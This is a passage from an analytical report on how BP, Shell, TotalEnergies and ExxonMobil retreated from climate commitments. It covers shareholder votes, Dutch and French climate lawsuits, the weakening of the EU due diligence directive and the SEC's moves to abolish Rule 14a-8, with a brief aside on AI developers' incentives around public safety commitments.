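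Most shareholders did not punish BP for the first retreat. Support for Follow This rose by less than two percentage points between 2022 and 2023. About 10% of votes went against Lund in 2023, up from 3% a year earlier, but opposition fell to 4% in 2024. Some investors were angry that BP had weakened its targets without a new vote after shareholders approved its net-zero report in 2022. British companies do not have to hold such votes, so these investors had no right to one.

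Opposition grew after the 2025 reset. Manifest's *Nearly a quarter of BP of investors vote against re-election of chair* (2025) reports that several large funds, including Legal & General, AXA Investment Managers and Robeco, objected that BP had not let shareholders vote on its new climate strategy. Some of the 24% who voted against re-electing Lund as chair may instead have objected to his support for the 2020 plan. Herron's *bp Chairman Lund re-elected to board despite protest vote* (2025) describes the vote as largely symbolic because Lund had already said he would leave.

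Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, if at least 20% of votes go against a board recommendation, the company should consult its shareholders and report back within six months. BP published its response in July 2025 but did not restore its production target. Unhappy shareholders got an explanation under the home country's rules, but no control over BP's strategy.

Shareholders had more success in 2026, when they blocked the board's attempt to revoke two climate reporting duties dating from 2015 and 2019. BP argued that newer disclosure laws had largely replaced them. The 2019 resolution was binding. Climate Action 100+ (2019), the investor group behind it, said it required "a business strategy consistent with the goals of the Paris Agreement". The board needed 75% of the votes to end the duties and won less than half.

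The reporting duties outlasted the production target because shareholders had approved the duties in binding resolutions, which the board could not remove alone. The board had set the target itself and could drop it without asking anyone. However, the duties did not stop BP from planning to produce more oil.

The board also kept a new Follow This proposal off the 2026 ballot, saying it did not meet the legal requirements. Legal & General opposed Manifold's election, and the proxy adviser Glass Lewis advised other investors to do the same, according to *bp shareholders reject key proposals amid pressure to boost upstream focus* (Ferman, 2026).

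The proposal on oil and gas spending came from six pension investors and the Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a shareholder advocacy group. It won more support than any earlier proposal that BP's management opposed. It asked BP to show that new oil and gas projects would earn enough money, so an investor could support it without caring about the climate. That may be why it did better than the proposals from Follow This.

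### The board since the reset

BP has replaced both its chair and its chief executive since the reset. Manifold replaced Lund as chair in October 2025, after Elliott had called for change, and Meg O'Neill became chief executive in April 2026. In May the board removed Manifold. Morningstar's *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that whistleblowers had accused him of bullying staff. Manifold called the accusations lies. Ian Tyler, already a director, became the permanent chair in September.

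None of these changes brought BP closer to its 2020 plan. O'Neill has put BP's American biogas business and its oil and gas assets in the British North Sea up for sale. Dave Hager, a former head of the American oil producer Devon Energy, became the senior independent director on 1 December 2026. BP intends to recruit more directors with oil and gas experience, according to Offshore Engineer's *BP Names Two Directors as Wider Board Overhaul Begins* (2026).

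### A mistake or a broken promise

Auchincloss told Blum that BP had gone "too far too fast" into clean energy. On this view, the 2020 plan was a commercial mistake that the reset corrected. BP's finances in early 2025 support this view. It had made only $381 million in profit in 2024 and had $23 billion of net debt. In October 2026 it expected to take a further charge of $3–4.5 billion on its low-carbon and related businesses, which suggests it had overpaid for some of them or expected too much of them.

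But poor investments in clean energy do not show that the production cut was a mistake, because BP could have stopped building wind farms, let its oil output decline and returned the spare cash to shareholders. The commercial case against the production cut depends mostly on the high oil and gas prices that followed the invasion of Ukraine.

The events of 2023 better fit the other reading, that BP dropped its promise once keeping it cost money. BP had record profits and its lowest net debt for almost a decade, and Looney was telling investors that the strategy worked. Fortune (2023) reported that BP's own economists had warned earlier that year that the world was running out of room for further carbon emissions, so BP had not decided that climate change was less urgent. Van Baal concluded that the company was "back in their comfort zone" because oil was profitable again.

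BP's shares rose nearly 60% in the year to April 2026, according to City AM's *BP suffers shareholder revolt over climate U-turn at crunch AGM*, but the war in Iran had pushed up the oil price, so the rise does not settle whether the reset benefited shareholders. It is also unclear whether BP's new oil and gas spending will pay off. ACCR estimates that the industry has lost an average of 71 cents of value for every dollar spent on conventional exploration since 2000. ACCR campaigns against such spending, so its estimate deserves some caution, but BP has not yet published the evidence that the pension funds requested. In *BP results leave shareholders waiting for evidence of upstream spending discipline*, ACCR calls on BP to provide it at its strategy day on 15 December 2026.

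## Shell and TotalEnergies in European courts and under EU law

BP's directors could drop their production target because nobody outside the company could force them to keep it. Dutch environmental groups tried to have a court force Shell to cut its emissions. In April 2019 Milieudefensie, the Dutch member of Friends of the Earth, sued Shell together with six other organizations and more than 17,000 individuals. They argued that the company had a legal duty to make the cuts, whatever it had promised.

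The claimants initially won. On 26 May, The Hague District Court (2021) ordered Shell to cut its net emissions, including Scope 3, by 45% by the end of 2030, compared with 2019. According to LSE's Grantham Research Institute, this was the first time any court had ordered a company to cut emissions across its value chain.

### From a duty of care to a number

No Dutch statute limited how much Shell could emit, so the groups suing it relied on Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, which makes it unlawful to breach unwritten standards of proper conduct. Dutch judges have applied this rule to someone who left a cellar hatch open in a café. To apply it to Shell, the courts had to decide what proper conduct requires of a company that contributes to climate change.

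The judges began with the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. These rights bind governments, so the groups could not enforce them directly against Shell, but Dutch judges may use them to interpret a general duty. The judges also used the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding but had been endorsed by Shell. Because these principles extend a company's responsibility to harm linked to its products, the judges included the emissions of Shell's customers.

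The number came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The IPCC had found that the world would need to cut net carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 to have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The judges acknowledged that there was no agreed method for dividing this cut among companies, but they applied the global percentage to Shell, reasoning that everyone had to contribute and that Shell could do more than most. They measured the cut from 2019, when Shell's emissions were higher than in 2010, which made the target easier to meet.

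The order was also less strict than the percentage suggests. Shell had to achieve the required emissions cut in its own operations, but it only had to make a serious effort to cut emissions from its suppliers and customers.

The judges ordered Shell to act because they considered its climate plans too vague and non-binding to satisfy the duty of care. Shell had an ambition for 2050 but no emissions target for 2030, and it had made its progress conditional on society moving at the same speed. In April 2020 it had also warned investors that its operating plans and budgets did not yet reflect its net-zero ambition.

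### Why the appeal judges removed the number

The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order on 12 November 2024 but held that companies like Shell must still limit their emissions, even where no statute requires it. Shell had argued that only legislators could make such decisions. The court replied that neither the Dutch nor the European legislature had said that existing climate laws were the full extent of a company's obligations.

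But they could not turn this duty into a percentage. The 45% figure was a global average, and some countries and industries would need to cut more than others. If Shell sells gas to a factory that used to burn another company's coal, Shell's Scope 3 emissions rise, but total emissions may fall because gas pollutes less than coal. A fixed target for Shell could therefore discourage a sale that lowers total emissions.

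The judges then looked for a percentage specific to oil and gas. Even after Milieudefensie converted the experts' figures to the same base year, the required cuts by 2030 ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas. The International Energy Agency had also changed its estimates. Its 2021 path to net zero included a 35% cut in oil and an 18% cut in gas, but two years later the figures were 28% and 23%. The judges declined to base a legal limit for one company on a forecast that kept changing.

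The appeal judges also doubted that the order would reduce emissions. Almost two-thirds of the emissions from burning the fuel Shell sells come from fuel that other companies produced. Shell could meet a Scope 3 target by no longer reselling this fuel, but another trader could then sell it to the same customers. In 2021 the lower court had doubted that competitors would replace Shell so completely. The appeal judges required Milieudefensie to show that limiting Shell's sales would reduce emissions, and found that it had not. Its experts had cited research on limiting oil and gas production across the United States, but other companies could offset a limit on one company's sales more easily than a nationwide limit on production.

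The court had a different reason for not ordering Shell to cut emissions from its own operations. A Dutch court can order a company to prevent a future breach only if the breach is a real threat, and the judges saw no such threat here. Shell had by then promised to cut these emissions by 50% between 2016 and 2030, which equals a 48% cut from 2019 and is more than Milieudefensie wanted. It had already achieved a 31% cut by the end of 2023. Milieudefensie objected that Shell had weakened targets before, but the judges did not think this was enough to show that it would miss this one.

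Shell's vague pledges therefore hurt it in 2021, but a specific pledge protected it in 2024. Shell announced its 50% operational target in October 2021, five months after losing the first case, so the lawsuit may well have encouraged it. But BP raised its own operational target to 50% in February 2022 without any court order. Both companies could make such cuts without selling less oil, so the cuts are weak evidence of whether a court can make a company keep a pledge that threatens its main business.

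### What Shell did while the order was in force

The 2021 order took effect immediately, even though Shell appealed. Shell's conduct between then and November 2024 is therefore a test of how much a court order protects a company's climate targets. The facts in the table come from the appeal judgment.

| Commitment | Strategy of 2021 | Position by March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions per unit of energy sold, by 2030 (from 2016) | 20% cut | 15–20% cut |
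| Emissions per unit of energy sold, by 2035 (from 2016) | 45% cut | Dropped |
| Oil production until 2030 | Fall of 1–2% a year | Steady at about 1.4 million barrels a day |
| Emissions from Shell's own operations, by 2030 (from 2016) | 50% cut | 50% cut |
| Emissions from customers' use of oil products, by 2030 (from 2021) | No target | 15–20% cut |

Shell changed its emissions targets only weeks before the appeal hearings of April 2024. It said it dropped the 2035 target because of "uncertainty in the pace of change in the energy transition". It also dropped its expectation that about half of its total spending in 2025 would go to low-emission or emission-free products. When the judges asked why, Shell said it had chosen a different measure of low-carbon investment after feedback from analysts and investors.

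The order did not prevent any of this because its only deadline was the end of 2030. Shell could weaken its plans in 2024 without breaching the order, and Milieudefensie could not prove that Shell would miss a target six years away. An order with yearly limits would have been easier to enforce, but the judges would have had to set several targets instead of one.

Shell's reported emissions fell by 26% during the case, from about 1,630 million tonnes in 2019 to 1,200 million in 2023, which took Shell more than halfway to the court's target. However, emissions from burning the oil and gas that Shell produced itself fell by 43%, and The Hague Court of Appeal attributes the size of that fall to Shell selling production assets. The new owners could keep producing, as with BP's planned sales. Milieudefensie wanted the court to rule that such sales did not count, but the appeal judges refused to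 consider the request because Milieudefensie had not filed its own appeal.

### The move to Britain

In November 2021, less than six months after the order, Shell announced that it would move its headquarters and tax residence from the Netherlands to Britain. It had been incorporated in England since 2005 but managed from The Hague. It completed the change in early 2022 and dropped "Royal Dutch" from its name.

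Shell said it was leaving the Netherlands to replace its two classes of shares with one, buy back shares faster, and buy and sell businesses more easily. The two classes existed largely because of a Dutch tax on dividends, which the Dutch government had tried and failed to abolish in 2018. Shell also said that the move would not affect the climate case, although the timing could suggest that it was leaving to escape Dutch climate law.

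Later events in the case support Shell on that last point. The appeal judges treated Shell as a British company and still applied Dutch law. EU rules on environmental damage let people who suffer harm rely on the law of the country where the damage occurs, and climate change damages the Netherlands wherever Shell has its offices. Shell at first objected to applying Dutch law but withdrew the objection in September 2023, almost two years after announcing the move.

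Shell may still have preferred British politics, or expected fewer new cases in Britain. In 2023 the High Court in London refused to let ClientEarth, an environmental law group that owned a few Shell shares, sue the company's directors over their climate strategy. But Britain also has a legally binding net-zero target for 2050, so moving there was not an obvious way to avoid climate policy. The tax and share structure are enough to explain the move, so it is weak evidence that strict home countries drive companies away. It is better evidence that a company cannot easily escape a court by changing its address when the claim depends on where the harm occurs.

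### The Supreme Court and a second case

Milieudefensie took the first case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard both sides on 22 May 2026. AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Milieudefensie wanted a binding target, while Shell said one would be ineffective and counterproductive. The court will examine whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons, but will not consider new facts (Insurance Journal, 2026). Milieudefensie therefore cannot fill the gap in its evidence about Shell's fuel sales.

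The next step is an advisory opinion from the court's Advocate General. Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026) gives expected dates of the end of 2026 for the opinion and the first half of 2027 for the ruling. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, allows for a ruling as late as the third quarter of 2027. By then Shell would have little more than three years to meet a 2030 target.

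Milieudefensie filed a second case against Shell in April 2026, seeking to make it stop drilling in new oil and gas fields and meet interim targets for reducing its emissions between 2030 and 2050. This claim avoids two weaknesses of the first. Shell could not comply with a drilling ban by ceasing to resell other companies' fuel, and interim targets would let a court intervene before the final deadline. The appeal judges also left the question of new fields open in 2024, when they said that Shell's planned investments in them might conflict with its duty of care.

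Courts in other European countries need not follow the Dutch example. In May 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on climate cases against the carmakers BMW and Mercedes-Benz and did not accept that it had a role in setting companies' duties to cut emissions. Chambers calls this the first final judgment by a top European civil court on whether civil law requires companies to reduce emissions. German and Dutch companies are subject to the same EU climate legislation, so the difference comes from national law and how far national judges are willing to extend it.

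### When a climate pledge misleads customers

In 2022, Greenpeace France, Friends of the Earth France and the campaign group Notre Affaire à Tous sued the French oil company TotalEnergies over a pledge it had made, under consumer law that prohibits misleading commercial practices. In October 2025 the Paris Judicial Court ruled partly in their favour.

The court objected to statements on TotalEnergies' French customer website about its ambition to become carbon neutral by 2050 and to be a major player in the energy transition. Customers could conclude that buying its gas or electricity would help create a low-carbon economy, while the company was still investing in more oil and gas. The judges ordered it to remove the statements within a month, with a daily penalty for delay, and to publish the ruling on its website. They also awarded each group a few thousand euros, but rejected complaints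 about how the company promoted natural gas and biofuels.

The ruling shows that a company can become liable for a voluntary pledge. But the liability was for misleading people, so TotalEnergies could comply by deleting a few sentences. Consumer law made the company's description of itself more accurate without requiring it to cut production or even keep its 2050 goal.

Campaigners hope that such cases will deter false pledges. The cases could also deter honest ones, since a company can avoid the legal risk by making no pledge. They should deter fewer honest pledges if courts punish only those that a company's current business contradicts, as the Paris court did. A company that sets a demanding target and openly reports how much it still invests in oil would then run much less risk. Its lawyers might still advise against the target, because they cannot be sure how a judge will later interpret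 an ambition for 2050. The damages in Paris were too small to deter a company of TotalEnergies' size, but the publicity and the precedent may matter more.

A cautious company can also keep the pledge but attach conditions, as Shell did in 2020 with its warning about operating plans and budgets. Such conditions make it harder to argue that the company deceived investors, but Shell's helped persuade the Dutch judges in 2021 that its ambition was not a real commitment. A company can also move the pledge from advertisements to investor documents, where consumer law has less reach but securities law applies.

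A legal duty that applies to every large company removes the incentive to stay silent. Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out plans to prevent serious harm to people and the environment. On 25 June 2026, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must take its customers' emissions into account, according to Euronews' *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions* (2026). This case was separate from the advertising case, and the duty did not depend on what the company had told its customers.

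TotalEnergies had argued that it had no influence over those emissions and that an obligation to reduce them would be ineffective. Milieudefensie reports that the French judges rejected both arguments, and it has used their ruling against Shell. The second argument is similar to the one that succeeded in The Hague in 2024, but the French judges were applying a statute, while the Dutch judges had to derive a precise order from an unwritten rule.

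Like oil companies, AI developers could have a perverse incentive to make fewer public commitments. If courts enforce published safety commitments but no law requires developers to publish any, the developer with the fewest commitments faces the least legal risk.

### How the EU weakened its own law

In response to the June ruling, Sarliève (2026) asked in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?* whether legislators would act too. The European Union had recently removed the climate obligation from its main law on corporate responsibility.

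The EU adopted the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in June 2024. It required large companies to look for and address harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and much of their supply chain. They also had to "adopt and put into effect" a climate transition plan aimed at making their business compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. The plan needed targets for 2030 and every five years up to 2050. National regulators would enforce the directive, and people harmed by a breach could sue for damages in some circumstances.

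This would have addressed part of what courts found difficult, because companies would have had to set their own numbers and pursue them. But the obligation required absolute emissions targets only "where appropriate", and best efforts rather than a guaranteed result. Shell told the appeal judges that its target for emissions per unit of energy would be sufficient. It also pointed out that the legislators had considered requiring absolute targets and decided against it.

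The directive covered foreign companies with large sales in the EU, so Shell's move to Britain did not exempt it. The Hague Court of Appeal assumed that Shell would need a transition plan from July 2027. The directive also covered ExxonMobil, which gave the American company a strong reason to lobby against it. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, warned that the directive could make it impossible to stay in Europe.

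Governments outside the EU also opposed the directive. In December 2024, Qatar's energy minister threatened to stop selling gas to Europe if the EU fined his country's state energy company under it. In August 2025, as part of a trade agreement with the United States, the EU promised to try to prevent the directive from unduly restricting transatlantic trade. That October, the American and Qatari energy ministers wrote jointly to European leaders, asking them to repeal the directive or remove the parts the ministers considered most damaging. Europe could not easily ignore the two countries because it had become more dependent on their gas after Russia invaded Ukraine.

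Opposition also came from inside the EU. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany both called for the directive to be abolished in May 2025. In October the heads of TotalEnergies and the German engineering company Siemens asked for the same on behalf of 46 companies. The same month, a Paris court found that TotalEnergies had misled customers about its part in the energy transition.

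In February 2025, the European Commission had already proposed weakening the directive, in a package intended to simplify rules and make European companies more competitive. Its proposal kept the duty to adopt a climate plan but removed the explicit duty to carry it out. EU legislators went further in December and abolished the plan requirement. They gave the new version final approval in February 2026.

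| | Directive adopted in 2024 | After the simplification package |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Foreign companies covered | More than €450 million in EU turnover | More than €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Climate transition plan | Required | No longer required |
| Civil liability | Common EU rules | Left to national law |
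| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |

The order of events makes it hard to tell how much foreign pressure mattered. The Commission proposed its changes before the trade agreement and the ministers' letter, and many European businesses wanted the same result. But legislators removed the climate plan only after the American and Qatari campaign had intensified. Foreign governments probably pushed further a retreat that European politicians had started for their own reasons.

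The EU kept its due diligence requirements on human rights and environmental harm for the largest companies. It also kept a separate law on sustainability reporting, although the same legislative package exempted many companies from it. A large company that has a climate plan may still have to describe it, but EU law no longer requires it to have one.

When the appeal judges declined to set a percentage for Shell in 2024, they expected EU law to require a plan from the company within three years. The EU has since dropped that requirement, which leaves Shell with a general duty under Dutch law and no set percentage. TotalEnergies is under more pressure at home, because France's 2017 law stayed in force when the EU weakened its directive.

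## ExxonMobil and its activist shareholders

ExxonMobil has never promised to cut its oil production for the sake of the climate, so campaigners had no such pledge to hold it to. Some shareholders tried to change its strategy instead, and in May 2021 they elected three new directors despite management's opposition. The company now plans to produce far more oil and gas than it did then.

### What American shareholders can compel

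Most shareholders in a large American company do not attend its annual meeting. They vote by proxy, filling in a card from the company that authorizes someone else, usually its managers, to cast their votes. Under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, the company must include a qualifying shareholder's proposal with these voting materials. A small investor can therefore put a proposal to every other shareholder without paying to contact them. Someone who has held shares for three years needs only $2,000 worth to qualify.

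A company can exclude a shareholder proposal if, for example, it concerns ordinary business decisions or similar proposals recently won too few votes. The SEC (2019) proposed raising the required support from 3%, 6% and 10% to 5%, 15% and 25%, depending on how often shareholders had already voted on the subject. It adopted the higher thresholds in 2020.

These proposals are usually advisory, because state law gives the board the power to run the company. In 2017 a majority of ExxonMobil's voting shareholders asked it to report on the risks that climate policy posed to its business. BlackRock and Vanguard, which manage funds that own shares in almost every large company, supported the request. ExxonMobil published a report the next year and kept its plans to expand.

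Shareholders can also vote against directors. If there are no rival candidates, a director who loses the vote typically has to offer to resign, but the other directors decide whether to accept. An investor has more power if it nominates rival candidates, because those with the most votes take the seats, whatever the board wants. This is also much more expensive, since the investor has to campaign for votes.

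Private talks cannot force a company to act, but a large investor can use them to warn a board how it intends to vote. *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (Van Wert, 2021), a business school case study, reports that ExxonMobil did not let shareholders meet its independent directors before 2021. Investors therefore had to raise any concerns about management with the managers themselves.

### The Engine No. 1 campaign

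Engine No. 1, a new investment firm in San Francisco, announced on 7 December 2020 that it would nominate four directors to ExxonMobil's board. Argus Media's *Investors challenge ExxonMobil on multiple fronts* puts its stake at $40 million, or about 0.02% of the company. Elliott's later stake in BP was worth about a hundred times as much. But CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, supported Engine No. 1 from the start and owned more than $300 million of ExxonMobil shares.

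Engine No. 1's letter to the board, published in its *Schedule 14A* (2020), was mostly about money. Over ten years, ExxonMobil's shareholders had lost 20%, including dividends, while the S&P 500 had returned 277%. The company's annual return on capital in oil and gas production had fallen from about 35% in 2001–2010 to about 6% in 2015–2019. In 2018 it had nevertheless planned to spend about $30 billion a year to raise its output by a quarter, to 5 million barrels a day by 2025. Engine No. 1 also calculated that ExxonMobil was investing in reserves that needed an oil price above $87 a barrel to be profitable, compared with $47–60 for its competitors.

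Engine No. 1 wanted ExxonMobil to invest more in clean energy and, as BNN Bloomberg reported, to adopt a net-zero goal, which it called "not just a climate issue but a fundamental investor issue". But its main argument was that even if demand for oil kept growing, ExxonMobil had no obligation to spend heavily on projects with poor returns.

This argument could appeal to investors who rarely supported climate campaigns. From 2015 to 2019, BlackRock and Vanguard backed fewer than 5% of shareholder proposals on environmental, social and governance issues. Charlie Penner, who led Engine No. 1's campaign, held more than a hundred meetings with large investors. ExxonMobil responded by appointing three new directors of its own choice in February and March 2021. The appointments satisfied D.E. Shaw, another hedge fund pressing the company, but Engine No. 1 continued its campaign.

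The table shows how its candidates did. The three large public pension funds in Van Wert's tally supported all four.

| Candidate | Background | Votes | Support from the largest fund managers | Elected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaisa Hietala | Ran renewable fuels at the refiner Neste | 1.51 billion | BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street | Yes |
| Gregory Goff | Ran the refiner Andeavor | 1.43 billion | BlackRock, Vanguard | Yes |
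| Alexander Karsner | Former US assistant energy secretary | 1.22 billion | BlackRock, State Street | Yes |
| Anders Runevad | Ran the wind turbine maker Vestas | 0.30 billion | None | No |

The three fund managers held about 21% of ExxonMobil's shares. Only 72% of shares were voted, so the managers controlled almost 30% of the votes cast, and Engine No. 1 could hardly have won without their support. Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021) called the contest the first board election to be decided on environmental, social and governance issues. The law firm found the result more surprising because individual investors, who usually side with management, reportedly owned 40% of the company.

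The fund managers gave more mixed reasons. Vanguard said it had considered the board's ability to oversee risk and strategy, as well as how ExxonMobil would cope with the energy transition. Other votes at the same meeting suggest that investors also cared about how campaigners framed the issue. A request for a report on climate lobbying won 64.2% of the vote and one for an analysis of climate scenarios won 49.4%, but a proposal presented as a "greenwashing audit" won only 5.4%.

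### What the new directors changed

Argus Media noted that a tiny hedge fund's nominees held a quarter of the board. They still needed support from some of the other nine directors to change anything. The table compares ExxonMobil's position around the time of the campaign with its latest plans.

| | Before the May 2021 vote | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas output | 3.8 million barrels a day in 2020 | 4.5 million so far in 2026; 5.5 million planned for 2030 |
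| Capital spending | $30 billion a year planned in 2018, cut to $20–25 billion in November 2020 | $28–33 billion a year planned for 2026–2030, as of December 2024 |
| Low-carbon investment | $3 billion planned over five years | About $20 billion planned for 2025–2030 |
| Its own emissions | Cuts per unit of output by 2025 | Deeper cuts per unit by 2030, and net zero by 2050 |
| Customers' emissions | No target | No target |

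ExxonMobil had already cut its spending plans a week before Engine No. 1's letter, after the pandemic reduced demand for oil. Engine No. 1's *Schedule 14A* (2021) predicted that this discipline would "likely prove fleeting" unless the board changed. The board changed, but by the end of 2024 ExxonMobil planned to spend about as much each year as it had in 2018. Because of inflation, that amount bought less than it had in 2018, and ExxonMobil had also grown through its purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, a large Texas producer, which it agreed to in October 2023.

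ExxonMobil now expects to produce 5 million barrels a day in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *ExxonMobil Targets 5 Million Barrels of Oil Equivalent a Day in 2027* (2026). Before the campaign, it had aimed to reach that level in 2025. The pandemic could easily explain the delay of about two years. Part of the increase also came from wells that Pioneer already owned.

Engine No. 1's financial argument had more success. ExxonMobil reports that its earnings per barrel have doubled since 2019, and it expects a return on capital of more than 17% in 2030. *Transformation delivering higher earnings, stronger cash flow, and greater returns* (2025) also claims that the company had the best five-year shareholder returns of any large investor-owned oil company. That period starts on 1 December 2020, when ExxonMobil's shares were still cheap after the pandemic, and higher oil prices helped all its competitors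 too, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better board decisions.

Engine No. 1 needed a financial argument to win over BlackRock and Vanguard, but relying on that argument also limited what the campaign could do for the climate. It restrained production only while returns were poor, because investors who object to new oil fields for earning too little have no reason to object once the fields earn enough.

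ExxonMobil did become more ambitious about low-carbon businesses such as carbon capture, hydrogen and lithium. Its planned spending on them grew from $3 billion to $30 billion by December 2024, though the later figure covers more kinds of project and includes spending to cut the company's own emissions. A year later it reduced the plan to $20 billion, according to AFP's *ExxonMobil slows low-carbon investment push through 2030* (2025). ExxonMobil (2025) said that the pace would depend on "supportive policy" and on customers' demand for lower-emission products. The company had therefore left itself free to spend less, and it did so when the political climate changed.

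### Making it harder to challenge the board

In January 2024, ExxonMobil sued Follow This and the American investment firm Arjuna Capital over their shareholder proposal for faster emissions cuts, including in Scope 3. A company that wanted to leave a proposal off the ballot would normally have asked SEC staff for a no-action letter, which meant that the staff would not object. ExxonMobil instead went straight to a federal court in Texas.

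ExxonMobil argued that the proposal interfered with ordinary business and had already failed too often. Support for Follow This's proposals at the company had fallen from about 27% in 2022 to about 11% in 2023. Under the SEC's 2020 rule, a subject on its second vote needed 15% support to be resubmitted. The 2023 result would have met the previous threshold of 6%.

The two groups withdrew the proposal within weeks, but ExxonMobil continued the case because they could file it again. In May the judge dismissed the claim against Follow This, which is Dutch, for lack of jurisdiction. He dismissed the rest in June after Arjuna promised not to submit another such proposal. ExxonMobil got what it wanted from Arjuna without winning a ruling that the proposal was improper. CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, voted against all of ExxonMobil's directors in protest, but the other shareholders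 re-elected them comfortably. In 2025 the company's ballot contained no shareholder proposals.

ExxonMobil next turned to its individual shareholders, many of whom do not vote. In September 2025 it launched a programme that lets them give a standing instruction to vote with the board at every meeting until they cancel. The programme offers no equivalent instruction to vote against the board. Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Investors Approve Texas Redomicile Plan* (2026) reports that less than 25% of votes supported a proposal to modify the programme in May 2026.

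At the same meeting, 71.3% voted to move the company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas. ExxonMobil has been headquartered in Texas since 1989, but its legal home had been New Jersey since 1882, when it was part of Standard Oil (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The chief executive, Darren Woods, said Texas had created an environment in which the company could maximize shareholder value. A 2025 Texas law also reduces the threat of shareholder lawsuits (Dang and Kumar, *Exxon Wins Shareholder Backing for Legal Move to Texas*, 2026). The two leading proxy advisers, which advise investors on how to vote, opposed the move for this reason, according to *ExxonMobil shareholders approve moving company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas* (Texas Public Radio, 2026).

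Texas Stock Exchange's *TXSE Welcomes Exxon Shareholder Vote to Redomicile to Texas* (2026) credits the result to individual investors and ExxonMobil's "innovative approach" to them, though the exchange has an interest in attracting companies to the state. Bloomberg Government's *In Exxon's Texas Move, Asset Manager Clout Eclipses Proxy Firms* instead infers from the margin that some or all of the three largest fund managers, which held 22% of the shares, supported the move. If all three had opposed it and turnout was the same as in 2021, support would have been below 70%, so at least one probably voted for it or abstained. In 2021, the same three firms had helped defeat ExxonMobil's management.

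### The turn against climate-minded investing

Republican-led states had meanwhile put political pressure on fund managers. In 2021 Texas barred its state funds from investing in financial companies that officials judged to be boycotting the oil and gas industry, and others passed similar laws. A Texas school fund withdrew about $8.5 billion from BlackRock in March 2024. That November, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shareholdings to reduce coal production and raise energy prices, which the firms denied.

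Many of them also left investor climate groups. Vanguard quit the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in December 2022. In February 2024, the fund businesses of State Street and JPMorgan left Climate Action 100+, the group behind BP's 2019 climate resolution, and BlackRock limited its participation to its international arm. BlackRock left the Net Zero initiative in January 2025, a few days before the initiative suspended its activities.

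Support for climate proposals probably fell for reasons besides politics. The drop at ExxonMobil between 2022 and 2023 came before the coal lawsuit and most of these withdrawals. The company had just made a record annual profit, which gave investors less reason to complain. BlackRock also said in 2022 that new climate proposals were becoming too prescriptive. But once the lawsuits began, a fund manager that wanted to press an oil company had to consider its own legal risk, which it could easily avoid by voting with management.

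The federal government joined in after Trump returned to office. An executive order of December 2025 told the SEC to review Rule 14a-8, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World*. In May 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing its climate disclosure rule, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026). The rule would have made companies disclose their climate risks and many of their emissions, but the SEC suspended it in April 2024, a month after adopting it, because of legal challenges.

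The SEC had already withdrawn from most disputes about which shareholder proposals companies could exclude. Its staff stopped answering most requests for no-action letters in November 2025 and made this permanent on 14 August 2026 (Ballotpedia, *SEC makes shareholder proposal no-action pause permanent*, 2026). *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the end of decades of informal guidance. A company can now exclude a proposal without asking the staff's view, and the shareholder has to decide whether to sue.

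Shareholders filed only six such lawsuits in the 2025–26 season. SEC chairman Paul Atkins cited this number as evidence that the staff's involvement was unnecessary, and added that companies had excluded proposals about as often as before, according to *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The exclusion rate is better evidence than the number of lawsuits, because a small investor may accept an improper exclusion when suing would cost more than the shares are worth.

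### The proposal to abolish Rule 14a-8

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave decisions about shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents. As its main reason, the SEC now says that the power Congress gave it over how companies solicit votes does not include deciding which subjects shareholders may vote on.

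The SEC also gives policy reasons for rescinding the rule in a fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026). It argues that the rule forces the commission to interpret state law and has discouraged states from developing rules of their own. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, Atkins (2026) denied that the SEC was trying to silence shareholders. He expects states to design their own systems as they compete to attract companies.

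ExxonMobil's move suggests how states might compete for companies. Texas lets companies require shareholders to own as much as $1 million of shares before filing a proposal, 500 times the SEC's lowest minimum, according to Ballotpedia. The threshold applies only to companies that adopt it, and large pension funds could still meet it. But a state that wants to attract companies has to please the boards that propose the move. Shareholders can vote against moving, as the proxy advisers wanted ExxonMobil's to do, but fund managers under political pressure may be reluctant to lead the opposition.

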